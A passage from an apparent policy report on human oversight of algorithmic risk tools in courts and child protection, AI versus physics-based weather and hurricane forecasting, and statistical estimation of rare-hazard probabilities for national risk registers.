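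The evidence from Virginia is less direct. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation implies that judges' departures from the state's sentencing tool sent more people to prison overall but slightly reduced reoffending. The judges may have wanted that trade-off, so the result doesn't prove that they predicted badly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia judges differed widely in how well they understood risk assessment and in whether and how they followed it. A defendant's sentence could therefore still depend on which judge heard the case.

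Judges can also add bias when they override a tool's recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk tool to reform bail, but judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases didn't rise. Testing the formula alone for bias would have missed this problem, because it arose from how judges used the recommendations.

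Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research and concluded that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A tool that predicts better than judges may therefore make little difference when judges receive its predictions only as advice.

### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports better results from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there review new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and choose about 30% of them to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could also see a risk score for some families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children.

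The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. That chance was about 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection, which the staff could already look up. It did not use the new allegation. A team heard the allegation, looked at the score if one was available, and talked until everyone agreed. Staff consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

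Grimon and Mills measured the effects with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. They combined six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though the evidence for this is a little weaker. The teams investigated about as many families as before, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

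Seeing the scores had little effect on how often staff investigated children with high or low scores, so they did not choose better by following the score. With the score available, their notes more often mentioned other children in the family, who had custody, and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about what was happening now. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

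The agency also had a good reason not to investigate every child with a high score. It had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, so investigating them again might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills think staff considered where an investigation would make the most difference, which the model did not estimate.

The arithmetic of overrides doesn't apply to this trial, because the model made no recommendation for staff to override. They treated its output as one more fact about the family. The trial is good evidence for giving officials a model's estimate, but it doesn't show that they would be good at approving or rejecting a model's decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff who could see the score did at least as well as the model would have done alone. However, the trial had no group in which the model decided, and the estimated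 difference in harm is small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of hospital visit in advance but not how they would combine them, though other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or on how many children entered foster care. Staff with the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, which removed a large racial gap, but the sample included only 170 Black children.

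A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues gives more direct evidence that officials can catch a model's mistakes. Staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline sometimes saw miscalculated scores, and they were less likely to follow those scores. Grimon and Mills cite the study as evidence that experts can partly correct a model's biases by using context. However, staff may notice a miscalculated score because it doesn't fit the rest of the file. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular family, and then the file may offer no such clue.

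Two differences might explain why the Colorado staff benefited more from a score than most judges have. The staff worked in groups, whereas a judge decides alone. They also knew that the model had never seen the new allegation, so they knew what they could add. Grimon and Mills think both differences may have mattered, but they didn't randomly vary either one to test its effect.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

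Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so officials miss the model's errors. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model's advice even when it is good, which leads officials to reject correct estimates.

People can catch more of an AI system's errors when they have longer to decide. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants saw some incorrect predictions from an AI system. Participants disagreed with 48% of these when they had 10 seconds to decide and with 67% when they had 25 seconds.

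In the field, researchers have mostly found officials disregarding advice. The Dane County judge went against about a quarter of the recommendations, and the Colorado staff didn't favour families with high scores. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only a family's history. Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that staff had not come to rely on the score too much.

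Advice can still influence decisions in borderline cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. If judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without a recommendation, they were lenient in 65 to 70 with a lenient one. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for judges, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

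A judge might follow advice she doubts in order to protect herself, which is different from automation bias. Elections may encourage this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon went back to their usual practice, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Training judges to understand a model better won't help much if they follow or ignore it mainly to avoid blame.

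These studies don't show that automation bias is rare in government. The judges and social workers in them discussed or heard each case and saw the score as one part of it. An official who must approve hundreds of fraud alerts a day has less time and information for each one, so she is probably more likely to accept the model's output.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring a human check give the public little protection. He relies partly on evidence about how people override models. Experiments suggest that a model's advice can improve people's predictions, but that people usually misjudge when and how to depart from it. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has increased detention. Green concludes that human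 discretion can add inconsistency and bias instead of correcting the model's.

Green also thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his claim that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the underlying problems. Suppose critics of a benefit agency's fraud model show that a third of its flags are wrong. The agency can reply that an employee reviews every flag, and that may end the argument, even if nobody has checked whether the employee catches any errors. Green would rather make institutions responsible for overseeing algorithms than rely on individual officials.

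Supporters of human checks can reply that Green generalises too far. He wrote before the results from Colorado, where staff who could see a score protected children better, and before Angelova and colleagues found that a tenth of judges override the algorithm well. Removing the official also doesn't fix a faulty model. In Dane County, for example, the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge.

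A human check can serve purposes other than improving average accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* points out that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that people may want judges to have the power to override an algorithm when the data contain errors or a case is unusual. For example, somebody needs to be able to correct a defendant's file that contains another man's convictions. A few such corrections would hardly change a court's error rate, but they matter a great deal to the people concerned.

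These replies justify keeping the power to override, but they don't answer Green's complaint about legitimacy. An agency can't assume its staff will do as well as the Colorado teams, since most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not. If an agency defends a model by saying that a person checks it, the agency should be able to show how often that person finds an error and how often she creates one.

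### Other ways to arrange the check

Kandikatla and Radeljić distinguish three levels of control. With a human in the loop, a person actively takes part in decisions. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. With a human in command, people keep the final authority over the system and its purpose. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human in the loop where risks are medium or high and a human on the loop where they are low. This is sensible, but an agency also has to ask whether its reviewers can recognise the model's errors. If they can't, putting them in the loop will do the most damage in the most serious decisions.

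**Judging before seeing the score.** An official could write down her own estimate before she sees the model's, so that it can't influence her. The agency could then combine the two by a fixed rule. If the official's errors and the model's are unrelated and equally large on average, taking the midpoint halves the average squared error. But somebody still has to assess every case in full, so the agency saves no staff time. In Colorado, teams heard the allegation before they looked at the score, but the researchers didn't compare this with any other order. None of the field studies above tested whether a separate first estimate helps.

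Sending uncertain cases to officials and leaving the rest to the model reduces errors only if officials get fewer of the uncertain cases wrong than the model would. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. Only 30 of them are in the 600 cases where its estimate is close to 0% or 100%, and the other 170 are in the remaining 400 cases. If officials decide those 400 and get 140 wrong, the total falls from 200 to 170, and staff have 600 fewer cases to assess. If they get 200 wrong, the total rises to 230.

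Researchers have tested versions of this idea, mostly in simulations. In Rambachan's simulation for New York, the safest arrangement let the model decide only the extreme cases. Grimon and Mills studied a related rule, which an agency in Pittsburgh has used, that requires staff to investigate every family above a certain score. Among children with the highest score whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. The rule would have added little, because staff who could see the score had already found most of the children it would have protected.

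In the laboratory, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI system's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations of the predictions, this made people less likely to stick too closely to the AI's answer and improved the joint accuracy of the people and the AI. All of these designs are vulnerable because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. A man whose file contains someone else's convictions may get a very high score, so his case would never reach the officials who handle uncertain ones.

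Automation bias is hard to detect because the official and the model agree. An agency could give a random sample of the cases in which they agreed to a second official who can't see the score. It could also hide the score from the first official in a random tenth of cases, much as the Dane County researchers did in about half of theirs. Suppose officials match the model in 95% of cases when they see the score and in 70% when they don't. Seeing the score then raises agreement by about 25 percentage points. The agency would still need data on outcomes to find out whether the officials were right to change their minds. The Dane County trial shows that a court can collect this information, but the researchers didn't test whether regular audits make officials more careful.

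Officials can monitor the model as a whole instead of reviewing individual cases. They can track its calibration, its errors for different groups and any change in the cases it receives. Amsterdam did this in a pilot of its welfare model and dropped the project after finding that the biases had returned. Someone reviewing one application at a time would have had little chance of noticing the pattern.

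Local knowledge can also help with this kind of oversight. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 officials from three local health departments in Pennsylvania predictions of overdose risk from a model trained on the prescription records of more than five million patients. These records are unlikely to capture the fentanyl and drug mixtures involved in a growing share of opioid deaths. The officials saw uses for the predictions but worried that the model and its data wouldn't match the epidemic as it changed in their areas. The researchers collected opinions and didn't test whether the officials could have improved the predictions.

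Overseeing the model as a whole takes fewer people than reviewing every case, and results from thousands of cases show the model's faults more clearly than any single override could. But this oversight does not help a person whose file contains a mistake today, so an agency that relies on it still needs a way for individuals to have their own cases corrected.

### Keeping officials in practice

Officials can check a model only while they still know how to assess a case themselves. SAPEA warns that people get worse at analysis they no longer do, but the field trials are a poor test of this. In Colorado, the same pool of staff also assessed the control-group families without a score, so they stayed in practice throughout the 17-month trial. An agency that showed a score in every case for ten years might get different results.

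Staff turnover makes the problem worse. Grimon and Mills write that agencies often give child protection work to people with limited experience, many of whom soon leave. After a few years, most of the staff might never have assessed a family without a score. If the agency also sent only the uncertain cases to staff, new staff would rarely see an ordinary case and would find it harder to recognise what was unusual.

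Hiding the score in a random sample of cases would keep staff in practice and measure how much the score influences them. But if the score protects children, as the Colorado results suggest, some children in that sample would be at greater risk. An agency could avoid this by having staff practise on closed cases and then telling them what happened, though it often won't know what would have happened under a different decision.

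Officials also need to find out whether their overrides were right, which is much easier for some risks than for others. A weather forecaster who adjusts a model's forecast learns within days whether the change helped, but a judge never learns what the people she jailed would have done if released. The experts who review Britain's 95 national risks have few enough estimates to discuss each one at length, but most of the events are so rare that an expert could overrule a model throughout her career without learning whether she was right.

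## Weather and floods, where data are plentiful

Weather suits machine learning better than any other hazard that governments assess. Models can learn from decades of detailed records, and forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. In 2025, a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes up to three days ahead more accurately than forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. Machine-learning models are less reliable at predicting how strong the worst storms will become, and least reliable at predicting events unlike any in their training data.

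### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A machine-learning model learns from past weather what tends to come next, usually without using those equations.

Most of the training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather worldwide. Scientists make one by feeding old measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites into a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between them. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund.

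FourCastNet, one of the earlier learned models, describes the atmosphere by 20 quantities on a global grid. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, give its basic rule, which in words is:

weather in six hours = M(weather now, θ)

M is a neural network, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside it. In training, a program gives the network the weather at one moment, compares the network's prediction with the actual weather six hours later, and adjusts θ to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next starting point, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

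Errors grow along this chain. An error in the starting point that grew by 5% at every step would be 2.7 times as large after five days and 19 times as large after fifteen. Forecasters therefore run a model many times with small variations and use the whole set of runs, called an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs put a town above 35°C on Friday, the forecast probability is about 20%. Physics-based ensembles need a supercomputer, whereas a learned model can make a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

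Physics-based models are still necessary. Most learned models start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system helped to produce, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Developers have begun to build models that work directly from measurements, but for now a government that switched off its physics-based system would also lose the starting point for most AI forecasts.

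### Why weather probabilities can be checked

If a well-calibrated weather service gives a 10% chance of rain 1,000 times, it should rain about 100 times, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 81 or above 119. A service that forecasts for 50 towns every day could collect that many cases within months. (It would need more than 1,000 in practice, because one wet Tuesday can affect all 50 towns.)

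Daily feedback lets agencies check human probabilities as well. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center estimate by judgement the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 664 such forecasts they made for the Atlantic in 2025. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but over seven days, cyclones formed more often than forecast in areas given a 10–30% chance. People can evidently produce good probabilities when they get prompt feedback, which judges and experts on national risks mostly don't get.

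### The European Centre's AI system

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble that makes 51 forecasts at a time, alongside its physics-based ensemble. ECMWF's *Newsletter #184* reports that AIFS ENS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, though its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. A coarser grid can blur small features such as the core of a hurricane. The first version learned from ERA5 data for 1979–2017 and from ECMWF's own estimates of the weather in 2016–2023, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

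Large forecast errors matter more to emergency planners than average ones. Verification slides from ECMWF (2026) show that its AI ensemble typically made 10–20% fewer large temperature errors than its physics-based ensemble in forecasts five days ahead, outside the tropics, from December to February. The AI ensemble was not always better over Europe. ECMWF did this evaluation itself, but both ensembles are its own.

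AI forecasts also change less from one run to the next, according to a review in ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*. This matters to a mayor who has to decide whether to order an evacuation, because forecasts that shift a storm's predicted path towards her town in the morning and away at night are hard to act on, even if they are right on average.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center publishes a forecast of each storm's position and strongest winds, which it later compares with what the storm did. Its forecasters first used AI models in real time in 2025. The table uses data from Cangialosi and colleagues to compare the average errors of the official forecast and Google DeepMind's model on the same set of forecasts. Position errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and wind errors in knots (1.85 km/h).

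| | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic position, Google | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific position, Google | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic winds, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic winds, Google | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
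| Eastern Pacific winds, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific winds, Google | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

Google's model predicted storm positions with 18% less error than the forecasters did three days ahead in the Atlantic, and 22% less five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The two were about equally accurate on wind strength in the Atlantic, but the forecasters were more accurate in the eastern Pacific at every range.

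The forecasters could often see Google's forecast before they issued their own, so they would have predicted storm positions more accurately by copying it. But they could not have known that in June, when they had a dozen other models to choose from. Picking the best model after the season overstates its skill. The samples are also small. The five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts, all for the few storms that lasted at least five days.

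A second good season makes luck a less likely explanation. By 10 September 2026, Google's model had again predicted storm positions more accurately than the official forecasts in both oceans, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The report, by the Florida television station Local 10, used figures from a former branch chief at the centre.

Other AI models have a more mixed record. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model also had lower position errors than the official forecasts, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says it showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity. Cangialosi and colleagues found little or no intensity skill in ECMWF's physics-based model either, so machine learning may not be the cause. A good average can hide failures on the storms that most surprise people. An earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather,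 predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on the rare typhoons that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

### Rivers with and without gauges

A flood forecaster has to predict the rain and then work out how much of it will reach the river and how high the water will rise. This is easiest on a river with gauges, which record its level or flow. If water takes two days to travel from an upstream gauge to a town, forecasters have already measured most of what will arrive tomorrow. A small, steep stream can flood within hours of a storm, so its flood forecast can be no more accurate than the rain forecast.

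Machine learning has most to offer on the many rivers that have no gauge. Engineers usually adjust a conventional river model to years of local flow measurements. A machine-learning model can instead train on many gauged rivers at once, using their rainfall and features such as slope, soil and drainage area. It can then forecast an unmeasured river from the same kinds of data. Researchers can test this by withholding the records from some gauges. For example, they might train a model on 900 rivers, forecast another 100, and then compare those forecasts with the measured flows.

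Such a test shows how well the model transfers to rivers like the ones with gauges. It is weaker evidence about a small river in a poor country if most of the gauges are on large rivers in rich ones. Rivers without gauges most need a learned model, but its calibration is hardest to measure there because nobody can routinely check the forecasts once it is in use. If the model keeps giving a 10% chance of flooding where the true chance is 30%, an agency with a gauge could detect the error after enough forecasts, but an agency without one may have only scattered reports of damage.

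There is also less evidence on the accuracy of AI forecasts for extreme rain than for temperature and wind. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, left rain out of their tests because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and warn that extreme rain may be too rare for reliable statistics. Zhang and colleagues mention one encouraging case, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. GraphCast, another Google model, predicted it well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

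### Taking the worst storms out of the data

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. They removed from FourCastNet's 1979–2015 training data every moment when sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes. It also shrank the dataset by a quarter. To check that the smaller dataset wasn't the cause of any failure, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the major storms left in.

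They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on data that included major storms predicted fairly well how these storms would strengthen, though they somewhat underestimated their intensity. The version trained without major storms predicted that a cyclone would strengthen until it approached the 988 limit and then barely strengthen further. When the researchers started it with a storm already beyond the limit, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

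An agency might not have noticed the problem beforehand, because all the versions forecast ordinary weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. A government that chose a model by its average score could pick one that fails on the first storm of a new kind, and forecasters would see no sign of the failure in the forecast itself.

The result was more hopeful when the researchers removed major storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. The model could still partly predict Category 5 storms there, apparently by using what it had learned from other oceans. Deep storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low, because they draw their energy from a different process. The model therefore needs similar events in its data, but they don't have to come from the same place.

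FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues tested only cyclones. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in the same way, but the experiment can't show that.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared three newer AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast on real record-breaking weather. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm.

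Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based forecast, but for record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

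One likely reason is that the models' training data contained nothing more extreme. A simple model might find the ten past days most like today and average what followed them. If no day on record was hotter than 38°C, that model can never forecast 39°C, and each extra degree of heat adds a degree to its error. Neural networks have no such strict limit, but Zhang and colleagues found that they behave as if they had a soft one. A physics-based model has less of a problem because its equations still apply at 39°C.

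A second reason is how developers trained these models. Suppose tomorrow will be either 40°C or 34°C, with equal probability. A model trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast should predict 37°C, which gives an expected squared error of 9. Predicting 40°C would give 18. The 37°C forecast is the best one by this measure, but if the old record is 39°C, the model will seem to have missed a record half the time. A single physics-based forecast describes one way the weather could develop, so it may well predict 40°C, whereas an AI model of this type gives the average of all the possibilities. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that Zhang and colleagues made an unfair comparison.

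Judging forecasts only on record-breaking days creates another distortion, because a forecaster who added three degrees to every forecast would do well on those days and badly on the rest. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and tried shifting all the forecasts up or down. The physics-based forecast still performed better. The shifts answer part of the objection, but raising every forecast by a similar amount can't restore the range of possibilities that averaging has removed.

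A fairer test compares AI and physics-based models that both forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared two Google ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and FGN's was 24% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the two AI ensembles. Records happened 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while the AI ensembles' probabilities roughly matched how often records occurred.

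Weather services usually correct the raw output of a physics-based ensemble with a statistical formula fitted to its past errors. When Wessel and colleagues did this, the share of records hotter than every run in the ensemble fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. But the corrected forecasts now predicted records too often, and their Brier scores were still worse than the AI models'.

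Even deciding which days broke a record was difficult. ERA5 showed 622,799 records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather showed 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly won when the researchers used the operational data, which developers had used to fine-tune them, but not consistently when they used ERA5. Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations settled the comparison in favour of AI, although half of the record temperatures at those stations were hotter than any run in the AI ensembles had forecast.

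This is strong evidence that the best AI ensembles now beat the physics-based one at forecasting heat, even record heat, though it covers only one year. It doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, so a model can learn about such heat from other places, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed major storms anywhere in the world from the training data.

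Cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values on average. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that copied it perfectly would too. The Hurricane Center's better results for Google's wind forecasts may be due to the system it used. Google's engineers developed that system for hurricanes with help from the centre's scientists, according to Michigan Public (2025).

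### When the climate moves

After 39 years of measurements in a steady climate, the next year has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of setting a heat record, because each of the 40 years is equally likely to be the hottest. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the climate warms by half a standard deviation of the year-to-year variation, the chance of passing a level that used to have a 2.5% chance rises to about 7%. Zhang and colleagues' data are consistent with this, with almost five times as many heat records as cold records in 2020. Warming therefore makes record heat more common, and learned models have the least training data for such events.

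Developers can retrain a model on recent data, as ECMWF did with data up to 2024 for the second version of AIFS ENS. Retraining helps with gradual change, but the new data can't include events that haven't happened yet. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest adding extreme events simulated by physics-based models to the training data, which would be another reason to keep those models.

Rivers can change faster than the climate. A new dam, a higher flood wall or a large paved housing estate changes how a river responds to the same rain, so even 30 years of good gauge records may no longer show how it will behave. An engineer who knows about the dam can tell the forecasting agency on the day it opens, but a model that learns only from past flows can't account for the dam until it has flow data from after the opening.

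### What forecasters still add

Forecasters compare models, allow for the known faults of each and settle on one forecast. The evidence that this makes storm-track forecasts more accurate is fairly weak. Between 2023 and 2025, the official Atlantic position forecasts were about as good as consensus forecasts, which combine several models by a formula. In 2025 the official forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 81 nautical miles at three days, against 87 to 99 for the three main consensus forecasts. Seeing Google's forecast may have helped the forecasters, but their forecasts were still less accurate than Google's.

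Forecasters have a better record on storms that strengthen quickly, which are among the most dangerous because people have little time to react. The centre defines rapid intensification as an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Between 2023 and 2025, the forecasters predicted more of these episodes than the models they were using, and did better on a score that also penalises false alarms. Google's model was available for only part of the last of those seasons, so this doesn't show that forecasters will keep outperforming it.

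The official forecasts also changed less from one to the next than those of several leading models, and were at least as accurate. When one new model run moves a storm's track 100 miles, a forecaster can hold off on changing the official track. That advantage may shrink if the learned models are as steady as ECMWF's review suggests.

The centre could measure its forecasters' contribution by recording each time they depart from Google's track and counting how often their track is closer to the storm's actual path. It would learn the outcome of every case within five days. If departures on ordinary tracks kept making the forecast worse, the centre could accept the model's track by default and have its staff concentrate on rapid intensification and unusual storms.

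Even with a more accurate track, someone has to decide which stretch of coast a hurricane watch or warning should cover, and the answer depends on how bad a needless evacuation would be compared with a missed one. The centre aims to issue a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive and a warning about 36 hours before. To show the public how uncertain the track is, it draws a cone on its maps from circles large enough to contain two thirds of its errors over the previous five years. For 2026, the three-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

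People also decide what to measure. Official track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because more data are available then, including measurements from aircraft that fly into the storm. Machine-learning models need those measurements too, so an agency that automated its forecasts and grounded the aircraft to save money could make the forecasts less accurate.

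## Earthquakes, epidemics, famine and attacks

Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts a year, but a government that estimates the chance of a pandemic may wait decades to see one. The number of past events limits how precisely a model or an expert can estimate a probability. Models predict well where one event sets off many others, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks, or where trouble tends to continue, as wars do. They have much less to learn from when the danger is a new war, a new disease or a new kind of attack. Experts have the same short records, so they can do better than models only if they know something useful that the records don't contain.

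### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a country has gone 70 years without a major chemical explosion. If explosions happen at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of n years without one is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a long quiet period very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a period this quiet would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

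For 70 quiet years, the upper bound is 3/70, or about 4.3% a year, which is roughly 20% over five years. The true chance could also be close to zero. The record is therefore compatible with four of the five likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register and is strong evidence only against the top one, which starts at 25%. The country would need about 7,500 quiet years to show from records alone that the five-year chance is in the lowest band, below 0.2%.

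A single event doesn't help much. One event in 100 years suggests a rate of 1% a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.6%. Over five years, that is a chance of between 0.1% and 24%, which again covers four bands. The interval narrows only as events accumulate:

| Events in 100 years | 95% interval for the yearly rate | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 to 0.056 | 220 |
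| 5 | 0.016 to 0.117 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 1.5 |

More computing power can't narrow these ranges, because a neural network would still have only one event to learn from. Anyone who gives a more precise probability must be using other information, such as what happened in other countries, how often smaller events occur, or what causes the event.

Finding out afterwards which forecast was right is just as hard. Suppose an expert gives a hazard a 3% chance over five years and a model gives it 6%. If the model is right, a government would need results from about 250 five-year periods, or more than 1,200 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Comparing the two across the whole risk register would be quicker, but it would test only their overall accuracy.

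### Making an estimate from a few events

Officials still have to write down a number. Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, proposes a simple way to get one. Rougier, a statistician who had worked with the Cabinet Office's national risks team, gives this formula for the chance of at least one event in the coming year:

p = 1 − [a / (a + 1)]^(m + ½)

Here a is the number of years of relevant records and m is the number of events in them. The result is usually close to (m + ½) / (a + 1). Iceland, for example, had 12 large explosive eruptions in 289 years, which gives 4.2% a year. Rougier starts the count in 1730 because a shipwreck and a fire in Copenhagen left gaps in the earlier records.

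The extra half an event comes from Rougier's starting statistical assumption, not from the record. It has little effect on the estimate for Iceland but a large effect when the record contains no events. After 70 quiet years, the five-year version of the formula gives 3.4%, a likelihood score of 3 in the register. Another common assumption, which adds a whole event, gives 6.7%, a score of 4. Nobody can tell from the quiet years which assumption is better.

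Rougier also objects to using confidence intervals, like those in the table, to tell officials how sure an expert is, because the intervals don't reflect when officials have to decide. He would ask the expert what range her probability is likely to fall in if she repeats the assessment in, say, five years. If her probability could change a lot, an official who can delay the decision has a reason to do so.

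This is useful for timing a decision, but a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate. After 70 quiet years the formula gives 0.7% a year, and after five more it would very probably still give 0.7%, although the true rate could be as high as 4%. An expert could likewise be almost certain that her estimate won't change and still know little about the risk.

There are two common ways to get round a shortage of years:

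- **Other places.** Rougier counts three major accidents in about 17,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide. Britain has 36 nuclear facilities, so he multiplies the rate by 36 and gets about 0.7% a year. This treats every facility as equally dangerous.
- **Smaller events.** The world has had three "super-eruptions" in 100,000 years, which gives a chance of 0.0035% a year. Researchers who also counted smaller eruptions, and assumed that frequency falls smoothly with size, got 0.0059%.

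Rougier suggests that officials use the formula for every hazard in the national assessment. They would find a public database, decide how far back its records are relevant, calculate the probability and publish it. Experts could then change the figure if they explained why, though the explanation might stay secret if the hazard is an attack. He advises against more complicated models, because they take far more work, depend on more assumptions and still leave out much of what experts know.

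The proposal automates little beyond the arithmetic. People have to decide which events and years to count, and those decisions largely determine the answer. The proposal would still improve on a percentage that nobody can trace to a record, because other people could see those decisions and dispute them.

### Aftershocks

Seismologists can't reliably predict when a fault that has been quiet for 200 years will cause a large earthquake. But thousands of aftershocks may follow a large earthquake, and these give a model plenty of data.

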